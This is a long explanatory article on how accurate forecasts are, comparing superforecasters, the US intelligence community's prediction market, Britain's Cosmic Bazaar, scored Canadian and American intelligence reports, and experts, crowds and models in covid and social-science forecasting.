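Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler published a longer reply for the company. They acknowledged that imprecise wording on its website had added to the confusion, and that it had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also offered an indirect argument that superforecasters would have beaten the ICPM in a contest between markets:

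- In year three, All Surveys Logit was 34.7% more accurate than the ICPM.
- In year four, the project gave superforecasters a market of their own. The company's chief data scientist found no significant difference between this market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions.
- A superforecaster market would therefore probably have beaten the ICPM by a similar margin.

The second step is the weak point, because a non-significant difference doesn't mean the two methods were equally accurate. In the project's fourth-year experiment, superforecasters' polls scored 10% lower than their market, but the overall difference between polls and markets was not significant.

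In the fourth year, the superforecasters' market scored 20% lower than the ordinary volunteers' market. If the ordinary market was still about as accurate as the ICPM, the superforecasters' market would have beaten the ICPM by about 20%, instead of the earlier estimate of 35%. Both estimates suggest that superforecasters would probably have won, but both assume that results from one season apply to another with different questions, so neither is reliable enough to replace a direct test. Such a contest would also compare the top 2% of one group with everyone who chose to trade in the other.

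The company's description of the winner has since become more accurate. A copy of its track-record page on Longterm Wiki credits the margin of over 30% to "Good Judgment", without mentioning superforecasters in that sentence. But the page still inaccurately describes the other side as intelligence analysts, with no mention of a market.

### Were the traders experts?

People often cite the 30% claim as evidence that generalists forecast better than domain experts. Ruhl doubts that the ICPM can show this, because intelligence analysts tend to specialise while the tournament's questions covered a wide range of subjects. For example, an expert on politics in the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble.

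Traders chose which questions to answer, so specialists may have stayed within their own fields. But Ruhl thinks some traders may have treated the market as a game, a break from work or a chance to try an unfamiliar subject. The ICPM was also open to any government employee or contractor with top-secret clearance, so some traders may not have been analysts.

One analyst had assumed that the market's users were bored people "who did not have an actual job". His comment is hardly evidence about their ability, but it suggests that some of his colleagues didn't take the market seriously and that busy specialists may have stayed away. To find out whether expertise helps, researchers would need to know each trader's field and compare forecasts inside it with forecasts outside it, as Tetlock did in his earlier study.

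### How the ICPM worked and why it closed

IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) in 2010. Its contracts covered events such as a North Korean nuclear test, and users traded in points because real money could have created conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes the market's forecasts as more accurate than those in written intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate ...* (Mandel, 2019) disputes the evidence for this.

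The market closed because no agency wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took responsibility for it at first, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their remit of researching new methods. Funding ran out in 2020. One interviewee estimated that analysts had cited the market in 10 to 20 finished intelligence assessments over its lifetime, or one or two a year.

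Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the agencies made so little use of crowd forecasts. Many interviewees gave more than one reason:

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office was responsible, and analysts had no career incentive to use the forecasts |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers didn't find numerical probabilities useful |
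| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and readers didn't know the forecasts' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to learn a new system |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People didn't trust a method they couldn't follow |

Some of the lack of interest came from reasonable doubts about whether the forecasts were useful. One interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another thought that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because their designers concentrated on questions they could score. A good Brier score doesn't resolve these doubts, since it measures accuracy on the questions asked, not whether a minister needed the answers.

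Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports Tetlock's suggestion that US agencies abandoned forecasting tournaments because the tournaments showed how inaccurate experienced professionals were. One of the interviewees speculated that middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. Such fears may have contributed, but the dispute over who should run the ICPM is a more mundane explanation. The market also gave probabilities without the reasoning behind them, and one interviewee said its forecasts were hard to cite under the rules for documenting sources.

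The interviews show what people familiar with the market believed, which may differ from the real causes. The researchers found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so the sample probably included more enthusiasts than the agencies as a whole. Even among these people, only 60% wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents worried that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

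Many interviewees thought the best remedy was a senior official who wanted the forecasts. Analysts would have a reason to use the forecasts if, for example, these appeared in the president's daily intelligence briefing. One interviewee said that a few stories of accurate forecasts that changed a decision might do more to persuade analysts than another study of Brier scores.

In February 2022, the University of Maryland and the company Cultivate Labs launched a public successor called INFER, which initially focused on science and technology. The National Intelligence Council backed the project and planned two further platforms for government staff. Ciocca and colleagues recommended that the new systems use polls instead of markets, partly because polls are easier to explain to analysts and policymakers. The officials they interviewed estimated, on average, a 74% chance that the US government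 would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years.

### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, or how far covid rates would fall. The main differences from the ICPM were that participants stated probabilities directly instead of trading, used only public information, and could come from many departments and several allied countries.

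In its first year, Cosmic Bazaar collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and several allied countries. By November 2021, the total had reached 19,000 forecasts. Arc Digital reports about 200 regular forecasters, with 30 to 40 questions open at any time. Participants forecast anonymously and compete in accuracy rankings, with no prize.

Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States. Its wide participation makes it worth studying how Britain persuaded so many departments to join. But the British government has not published the accuracy results, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts are better than the ICPM's were, or better than those in ordinary British intelligence assessments.

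In August 2024, four years after Cosmic Bazaar began, the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd forecasting software to combine numerical forecasts on "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The government was therefore still interested in the method, but it is unclear whether it wanted the software to continue Cosmic Bazaar or replace it.

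## How accurate intelligence reports are when scored as written

The US intelligence agencies mainly produce written reports, and the ICPM was a sideline. To score a report, someone first has to turn its words into probabilities. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) gives an invented example in which analysts write that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" and that they "cannot rule out" a clash between two groups. The analysts would not be wrong whether the country stayed calm or fell into civil war.

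### The official vocabulary

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, tries to limit this vagueness through Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts who state a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
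| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some of these bands are wide. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* cites a National Intelligence Council report, leaked in March 2026, in which analysts judged that even a large US assault would be "unlikely" to oust Iran's ruling establishment. On the official scale, "unlikely" covers anything from a one-in-five chance to nearly even odds.

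ODNI also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because the two mean different things. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how good the analyst's grounds are for that estimate. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Analysts often blur the probability of a judgement with their confidence in the evidence for it. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, describe US intelligence agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election. The assessment included a scale of likelihood terms, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers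 had to guess whether the agencies disagreed about the probability or about the quality of the evidence.

### What rounding to words costs

Friedman and colleagues estimated how much accuracy forecasters lose by using words instead of numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 Good Judgment Project volunteers had made on 380 questions, and replaced each number with the midpoint of its category. They did this separately with seven categories for the official terms, three for confidence levels (low, moderate and high), and two for phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is more likely true than false.

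Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 97% chance. Her expected Brier score is 0.029 on the short scale. It stays the same if she writes "almost certain", the official term, because the midpoint of that term is 97%. It rises to 0.048 if she writes "high confidence", which is scored as 83%, and to 0.078 if she writes "we judge", which is scored as 75%.

The table shows the average increase in Brier scores:

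| Group | Original score | Seven official terms | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' figures are so high partly because Friedman and colleagues calculated the percentage increase for each question and then averaged them. If rounding raises a score from 0.001 to 0.03, that question counts as a 2,900% increase, although the forecast has only gone from excellent to good. The superforecasters' median increases were 1.7%, 55% and 142%, but vague language still plainly does the most damage to the best forecasts.

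If analysts used the seven official probability terms consistently and readers knew the definitions, switching to numbers would improve accuracy only slightly for most people. Confidence levels and phrases like "we judge" reduce accuracy much more.

These results come from volunteers forecasting an average of 76 days ahead, so they may not apply to professional analysts or to longer forecasts. But the benefit of precision did not depend on education or skill with numbers, which suggests that analysts who dislike mathematics could still give useful numerical estimates. The benefit was larger among people who had received training in probability or worked in teams.

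### Canada's strategic forecasts

Analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat did give each forecast a probability out of ten in internal drafts, but removed the numbers before the reports went to readers. For example, they wrote that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. According to an article in Policy Options, the numbers helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean. The numbers also made it possible to score the forecasts.

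In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored the division's work from March 2005 to December 2011. They started with 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Analysts had given numerical probabilities for 1,943 of these forecasts, and 1,562 of those had a clear outcome. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts remained. Experts from outside the division judged the outcomes.

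The average Brier score was 0.074 on the short scale. In terms of the identity that separates calibration from discrimination, this was

0.240 (uncertainty) + 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) = 0.074

About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and few were between 40% and 60%, so the analysts did not get their score by staying close to 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. In about 95% of pairs containing one event that happened and one that did not, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the event that happened, compared with 91% for junior analysts.

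Mandel and Barnes compare these results with those of Tetlock's political experts. The Canadian forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes (0.182/0.240), compared with about 20% for Tetlock's best forecasters. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the 76% depends on how analysts phrased their forecasts. Analysts sometimes forecast that something would not happen, such as that distrust would prevent an alliance.

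Suppose 100 countries each have a 10% chance of a coup, and an analyst can't tell them apart. If she writes "10% chance of a coup" for all of them, her forecasts have no discrimination and explain none of the variance. If she instead writes "90% chance of no coup" for half of them, the uncertainty becomes 0.25 and her discrimination 0.16, so she appears to explain 64% of the variance. She knows no more than before, and her Brier score is 0.09 either way.

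The Brier score of 0.074 does not have this problem, but nobody else forecast the same events, so the study cannot show whether volunteers or a rule that predicts no change would have done better. It does show that these analysts' probabilities were reliable enough to use.

The exclusions do not seem to have made the analysts look much more accurate. When Mandel and Barnes added the forecasts with unclear outcomes, giving them partial scores, the average rose to 0.090. When they added the forecasts without numbers, treating words like "could" and "might" as 50%, it rose to 0.097.

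### Too little confidence

Tetlock's experts were overconfident, but the Canadian analysts were underconfident. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Their underconfidence was greater on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when they have to defend their work to managers and sceptical officials, whereas Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity.

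This kind of error is fairly easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes applied the usual extremising formula and got the best calibration with a = 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A simpler version, which used only the division's existing scale, changed 7.5 out of ten to 9, and 9 to 10, and reduced the gap to 4.6 points.

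The formula leaves discrimination unchanged, so by the identity the Brier score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060. This estimate is probably optimistic, because Mandel and Barnes chose the parameter *a* using the same forecasts they tested it on. The simpler version would also require analysts to declare some events certain, which few managers would allow. If officials have already learned to read the division's "likely" as "very likely", they would overreact to the corrected forecasts.

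*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a 2017 follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, covered 3,622 forecasts that gave no numerical probabilities, so they translated the wording into numbers themselves. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. The reports' key judgements were as accurate as forecasts in general, which is some evidence against the suspicion that analysts did well by making easy predictions. But Mandel and Barnes could code only 2,013 of the forecasts (56%). The rest may have been less accurate, and were probably less useful to readers.

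These good scores also hold only if readers understand the terms as the analysts do. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reanalysed the Canadian data and found that accuracy drops substantially when readers rely on their own interpretations. They recommend printing the numbers in the finished reports.

### American reports against the classified market

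Stastny and Lehner tested how accurate US intelligence reports were as readers understood them. They took 41 well-regarded reports from October 2012 to May 2014, covering more than 30 regions. Each report gave the agreed view of leading specialists from several agencies. They turned forecasts in the reports into 99 questions, which the ICPM's administrators posted on the market.

Most of the questions had to be more precise than the reports. For the invented passage about two groups, a question might be whether fighting between them would kill at least 100 people within a week before a certain date. Another 28 "fuzzy" questions, such as whether "elements of" one group would "seek to confront" the other's militia, kept the reports' looser language.

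Five experienced analysts, who had not traded in the market, then read the reports. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in this order:

1. Their own forecast before reading the report.
2. The forecast they thought the report implied, whatever they believed themselves.
3. The forecast it implied in the light of events since publication.
4. Their own forecast after reading.

The five readers had other jobs, and no question was read by all of them. Sixteen questions had only one reader. Stastny and Lehner compared each inferred probability with the market's price on the day the reader submitted it.

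The main measure was absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens has an absolute error of 0.30. The average was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the ICPM prediction market, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001). Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because it rewards people for moving every forecast to 0% or 100%, but the market also had better Brier scores.

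Rewording the forecasts does not seem to explain the gap. The market led by 0.127 on the fuzzy questions, which were closest to the original text, and by 0.107 on the precise ones.

### Did the market just have newer information?

The questions reached the ICPM between 13 and 237 days after the analysts published their reports, so traders had seen news that the analysts had not. Stastny and Lehner checked this in two ways.

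If news explained the market's lead, the lead should have been larger after longer delays. In fact it shrank:

| Delay before the question reached the market | Questions | Market's lead in absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10–35 days | 22 | 0.170 |
| 36–50 days | 53 | 0.117 |
| More than 50 days | 24 | 0.017 |

The second check used the readers' updated inferences, which allowed for recent events. Their average error was 0.394, well above the market's 0.302. On this measure, newer information accounts for about a fifth of the gap (0.022 of 0.114). It could account for more if the traders had collectively seen more of the news than a single reader. The first check is also limited, because questions from older reports may have differed in other ways. Together, though, the two checks make it unlikely that news was the main reason for the gap.

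### Poor calibration on both sides

Both the reports and the market greatly overestimated how often events would happen:

| Forecast | Reports: questions | Reports: share that happened | ICPM: questions | ICPM: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 10% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| Around 30% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| Around 50% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| Around 70% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
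| Around 90% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

The miscalibration component of the Brier score was 0.097 for the reports and 0.047 for the ICPM, against 0.016 for the Canadian forecasts. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were unusually hard.

The table also implies that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering 0% to every question would therefore have given an average absolute error of about 0.18, far better than either the reports or the market, and a Brier score of about 0.18 as well. In Mandel's reanalysis of the data, the market's Brier score was 0.188, which beat the reports' 0.252 but was no better than always answering 0%. These comparisons are approximate, partly because three questions had more than two possible answers.

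Such a rule would be useless to a government that wants warning of a crisis. The reports also contained analysis, which can apparently help even readers who disagree with a report's conclusion. In 37 cases, readers moved their own probability away from the report's forecast, and in 32 of these they became more accurate. One reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and finished at 25%.

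### Were the readers scoring themselves?

Mandel argued that the readers could not have put their own opinions aside. Each had written down a personal forecast just before being asked what the report implied, and reusing that forecast was easier than finding one number in a long report. The personal and inferred forecasts had a correlation of 0.52, and the five readers' average Brier scores for the two kinds of forecast had a correlation of 0.98. Mandel concluded that Stastny and Lehner had really compared the market with five analysts outside it.

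He also reported the readers' own scores, which the original paper had not compared with the market's:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| ICPM | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading | 0.194 |
| Reports, as readers inferred | 0.252 |
| Reports, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after reading | 0.150 |

Before reading the reports, the readers forecast about as accurately as the market, and afterwards perhaps more accurately (p = 0.087). Each reader forecast alone, which casts doubt on the idea that the market's success came from the wisdom of crowds.

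*A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (Lehner and Stastny, 2019) uses the example of someone who guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies the forecasts from a weather website. The two sets of numbers will be highly correlated because both are high in summer and low in winter, even though the guesses did not influence the copying. Likewise, a reader's personal and inferred forecasts should be correlated because they concern the same events.

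To measure the bias, Lehner and Stastny correlated each reader's inferences with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced those inferences. The correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when the inferences and personal forecasts came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations is 0.12, so they estimate that readers' own opinions account for about 12% of the variation in the inferred forecasts.

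This is a good answer to the concern raised by the correlation of 0.52. The 0.98 is also less damning than it seems, because it is based on only five people, who read different sets of reports. A reader who happened to get hard questions would therefore have scored badly on both kinds of forecast.

Lehner and Stastny also argue that bias would not invalidate their result. When analysts write "fair chance", the phrase may have no true numerical value, and what matters to a government is how its officials interpret it. On this view, a report can be inaccurate because its readers misinterpret it.

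### How much of the result survives

Stastny and Lehner's study still supports their narrower claim that the probabilities experienced readers inferred from these reports were less accurate than the market's. It does not show that the specialists who wrote the reports were worse forecasters than the traders, because nobody asked the specialists for probabilities.

Misunderstanding alone could account for much of the gap between the reports and the market. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the inferred probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. A random error with a standard deviation of 25 points in each reader's interpretation would produce roughly that much disagreement. Random error of that size adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to the expected Brier score, and the gap in Mandel's table is 0.064.

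But this can't be the whole explanation. Averaging the readers' inferences before scoring them would remove about half of this noise, and Stastny and Lehner say their results were essentially the same when they did this.

The claim that crowds explain the result has weaker support. Lehner and Stastny still suggest, plausibly, that combining independent forecasts works better than negotiating a consensus, but they don't explain in their reply why five people working alone matched the market. The traders also had other advantages over the specialists, since they chose their questions, revised their forecasts when they liked and learned how they had scored.

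### A better trial

Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to individual analysts or small teams, who would forecast in the conventional way. Some analysts would use the seven official terms and others would give numbers. Researchers could convert the terms to numbers by using the midpoints in Directive 203, or by asking the analysts and their readers what they took the terms to mean. This would separate the possible effects of the specialists' judgement, their choice of words and the readers' interpretation, which Stastny and Lehner's study combines.

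The trial would need a good many questions. Mandel's figures imply that the difference in Brier scores between an inferred forecast and the market typically varied by about 0.31 from one forecast to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.064, researchers would need

N = (2.8 × 0.31/0.064)² ≈ 180 questions

For a gap half as large, they would need over 700. The ICPM has since closed, so the agencies would also have to find another market or use a poll. Mandel thinks such trials are easy to design and the main difficulty is that agencies rarely allow them.

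### The case for routine scoring

Agencies could learn how accurate their reports are without a special trial. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress required reviews of how well intelligence analysts explain their uncertainty, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University. Directive 203 also requires agencies to review their reports regularly, and accuracy is one of its standards. But Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) found in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that reviewers graded how analysts had reached their conclusions and investigated famous failures without systematically checking how often the conclusions were right.

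One proposal is for analysts to enter their main forecasts in a database whenever they submit a report. Each official probability term would have a default number, such as 65% for "likely", which the analyst could change. When a forecast's deadline arrived, someone would record the outcome. The published reports would stay the same.

With these records, managers could find out whether the agencies' long review process makes forecasts more accurate or just blander. A good record would also give an analyst some protection after missing one big event. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite the Arab Spring, after which members of Congress accused the agencies of failure. Without a record of their other forecasts about the region, the agencies had little evidence to defend themselves.

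Some objections to scoring are easy to answer. Hundreds of outcomes can show that an agency's "very likely" events happen only half the time, even though a single outcome can't prove a probability wrong. Analysts can also be scored even though every crisis is unique, because the purpose is to measure their judgement, not to estimate how often identical crises occur.

The workload is a bigger concern, though still a modest one. Abbot Smith, an intelligence official, estimated that scoring nearly 20 years of national estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up by checking one judgement a day each. At 250 working days a year, they would check only 20,000 in 20 years, so the job would need five people, or four who each checked slightly more than one a day.

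Analysts also worry that officials will mistake numbers for results of formal statistical analysis. The Canadian division avoided this by keeping its numbers internal, but its readers then had to interpret the words themselves.

Making the scores fair is harder, because an analyst who covers a stable country will usually outscore one who covers a civil war. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest comparing only people who work on similar subjects and having independent raters judge in advance how predictable each question is.

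If promotions depended on the scores, analysts would also have a reason to record easy forecasts and leave difficult ones vague. ODNI already tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, but a manager would find it hard to prove that someone had done so. The Canadian results are reassuring about how well analysts can forecast when they record probabilities for internal use, but they are weaker evidence of how analysts would behave if their careers depended on the scores. An agency could reduce the risk by using the scores only for feedback at first, and by having someone other than the analyst who wrote the forecasts choose which ones to record.

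ODNI, which is responsible for reviewing reports across the agencies, has been losing staff. Griffin reports that its acting director announced a cut of about 30% in the summer of 2026, after an earlier round of similar size. The New York Times doubted that the new cuts were that large. Under Friedman and Zeckhauser's scheme, analysts would do most of the recording themselves, so individual agencies could start without a large central office.

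## Experts, crowds and statistical models in public health and social science

Studies of intelligence staff rarely record who was an expert on which question. Researchers in public health and social science usually know who the experts are, because they recruit epidemiologists to forecast epidemics and economists to forecast economic experiments. In most of their studies, experts beat the general public. Experts have done less well against practised forecasters and simple statistical models, and many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

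### Outbreaks of 19 diseases

The fairest contest between a crowd of experts and a crowd of generalists grew out of a tournament that Johns Hopkins University ran with Hypermind, a forecasting company. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes the tournament, in which 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months. The combined forecast was well calibrated and beat every individual, which is more than the crowd-error identity guarantees.

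The paper doesn't compare experts with generalists, but an unpublished extension does. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin describe it in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Hypermind tracked experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both. The experienced forecasters were 3% better than the experts, and experts with forecasting experience did best.

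A 3% lead on 61 questions is very little evidence. IFP counts 217 "forecasting problems", but these are the possible answers to the 61 questions, and the answers to one question are not independent. Suppose the experts had a Brier score of 0.200 and the forecasters 0.194, and that their forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points. Treating each question as yes/no for simplicity, MacKay's upper limit for the standard deviation of the gap is 0.1/√61, or 0.013, about twice the gap. If the standard deviation were at that limit, a study would need roughly 2,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

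technicalities and colleagues read the result in much the same way, and say that forecasters and health professionals "performed similarly". The experts may also have been unusually good. They had all chosen to enter a forecasting tournament, so an ordinary epidemiologist who had never put a probability on anything might have done worse. The success of people with both kinds of experience suggests that the two complement each other, although these people may also have been the keenest.

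### Epidemiologists in the first months of covid

Early in the covid pandemic, statistical models had few data to use, and governments had to rely on judgement. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States*, report 13 surveys of infectious disease modellers between February and May 2020. The experts gave probabilities for future cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and the researchers averaged these with equal weights. The average was more consistently accurate than any one expert, though on a given question there was usually an expert who did better, and nobody could have known in advance which one.

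The surveys had no comparison group, but Metaculus was asking its users similar questions. According to IFP, Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting the number of US cases and deaths by certain dates. Leech and Yagudin give no margin, and news was arriving so quickly that it could have mattered a great deal if one group made its forecasts a few days after the other. They also mention that one of the earliest warnings about covid came from an anonymous Metaculus user. This is much weaker evidence than the panel comparison, because among thousands of users someone will nearly always be right early.

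The general public did far worse than the experts. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. Everyone answered four questions about the pandemic's effects by the end of the year, giving for each a range they were 75% sure contained the right answer.

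| Group | Share of 75% ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|
| Experts | 44% |
| Public, most numerate quarter | 16% |
| Public, everyone | 12% |

A well-calibrated group would have scored about 75%. The experts were overconfident, but much less than anyone else. Skill with numbers didn't make up for a lack of knowledge about epidemics.

Averaging would not have helped much on the most important question, the number of British deaths by the end of 2020, because nearly everyone guessed too low. The median expert expected about 30,000 deaths and the median member of the public 25,000, but the real figure was around 75,000. The study also provides little evidence about how the two groups would compare on an ordinary disease, because it asked only four questions about one pandemic, and a single surprise, such as the size of the winter wave, affected several answers at once.

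No one in the public sample had a forecasting record, so the study doesn't contradict the result from Metaculus. Experts can be far better than a cross-section of the public and still no better than a group of volunteers who forecast as a hobby.

### Human crowds against epidemic models

By autumn 2020, researchers had plenty of data and many competing models. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, tested whether the models added anything to human judgement. They asked researchers and volunteers to forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Thirty-two people took part, and typically about six contributed to any one forecast. The main benchmark was an ensemble that combined all the other models research teams had submitted to a shared forecasting hub.

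These forecasts concerned quantities, so the researchers couldn't use the yes/no Brier score. They used the weighted interval score, which rewards ranges that are narrow but still contain the outcome. For a single 90% range from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y* above it, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/0.1) × (y − u)

and there is a matching term for outcomes below the range. Suppose one forecaster gives 900 to 1,100 deaths and another gives 700 to 1,300. If 1,050 people die, their penalties are 200 and 600, and the first forecaster does better. If 1,150 die, the first forecaster's penalty rises to 200 + 20 × 50 = 1,200, while the second's stays at 600. The full score combines several ranges of different widths with the error of the median forecast. Lower is better.

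Two weeks ahead, the results relative to the ensemble of models were:

| Forecast | Human crowd's score (models = 1) |
|---|---|
| Cases | 0.89 |
| Deaths | 1.26 |

The crowd's score was 11% lower (better) than the models' for cases but 26% higher (worse) for deaths. It beat the models on cases at all four horizons, even though its forecast ranges were too narrow.

A likely reason for the difference is that most people who will die of covid in two weeks' time have already caught it. A model can calculate expected deaths from recent cases, while a person has to guess the result. Future cases depend more on how people and governments behave. A human forecaster who reads that schools will close on Monday can allow for it at once, but many models can't until the closure affects the data.

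More than half of the crowd described themselves as experts in epidemiology or forecasting, so the study is a much better test of human judgement against models than of experts against amateurs. A follow-up in Britain in the summer of 2021 made both comparisons. The human crowd did about as well as the models on cases and deaths, although the ranking depended on details of the scoring. Self-described experts tended to be better calibrated than other participants on cases, but not on deaths.

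### Predicting the results of experiments

Economists can test each other's judgement by running an experiment and asking colleagues to predict the result before it is published. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to 18 versions of the task with different incentives, such as higher pay, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. They told forecasters the results of three versions and asked them to predict the average number of key presses in the other 15.

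The forecasters were 208 academic experts and several groups of non-experts, including students and online workers. The average of the experts' forecasts beat 96% of the individual experts. Its average error was 94 key presses, compared with 169 for a typical expert, on a task where people usually managed around 2,000. Academics who were more senior, more widely cited or specialists in the relevant field were no more accurate than the other experts.

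Experts as a group had smaller errors than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives. A forecaster can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose three incentives produce 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100 key presses. An expert who predicts 1,950, 1,940 and 2,120 misses by only 43 on average but puts the first two in the wrong order. A student who predicts 1,600, 1,700 and 1,800 gets the order right but misses by 300 every time.

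Which measure matters depends on the decision. A manager choosing the best incentive needs only the ranking, which on this evidence the students could have provided, while someone budgeting for the results needs the amounts.

DellaVigna and Pope also looked for good forecasters among the non-experts. Signs of effort and ability predicted accuracy to some extent, and the non-experts selected on this basis beat the academics. This fits the Good Judgment Project's experience that past performance is a better guide than credentials. However, DellaVigna and Pope compared the best non-experts with all the academics. Selecting the best academics in the same way would have made the comparison more equal.

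### Social scientists and societal change

Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, set social scientists a harder problem than a small, controlled experiment with key presses. They asked teams to forecast monthly changes in American society, in areas such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. Each team received past data and could use any method. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts covering the year from May 2020. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made 546 forecasts, and teams from the first could revise theirs using new data.

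The researchers measured accuracy by dividing each forecast's average error by the average month-to-month change in the past data. If life satisfaction usually changes by 0.1 points a month and a team's forecasts miss by an average of 0.15, the team's score is 1.5. This allows comparisons between surveys whose results barely change and surveys whose results change a lot.

The benchmarks were the average of the past data, a "no change" rule and a trend rule. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than very simple rules like these, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

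The second comparison puts the scientists at a disadvantage, because the public's forecasts were averaged, while the scientists' result is the average accuracy of separate teams. Combining the teams' forecasts would probably have reduced their errors as well. The comparison with the simple rules doesn't have this problem, because a rule's forecast isn't combined with others either. Its result resembles Tetlock's finding that political experts were less accurate than extrapolation, except that Grossmann and colleagues gave their experts the data and time to build a model.

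The first forecasts also covered the first full year of the pandemic, and theories about ordinary social change might do better in ordinary times. But the simple rules were no better suited to forecasting such a year, so the pandemic can't excuse the scientists for failing to beat them.

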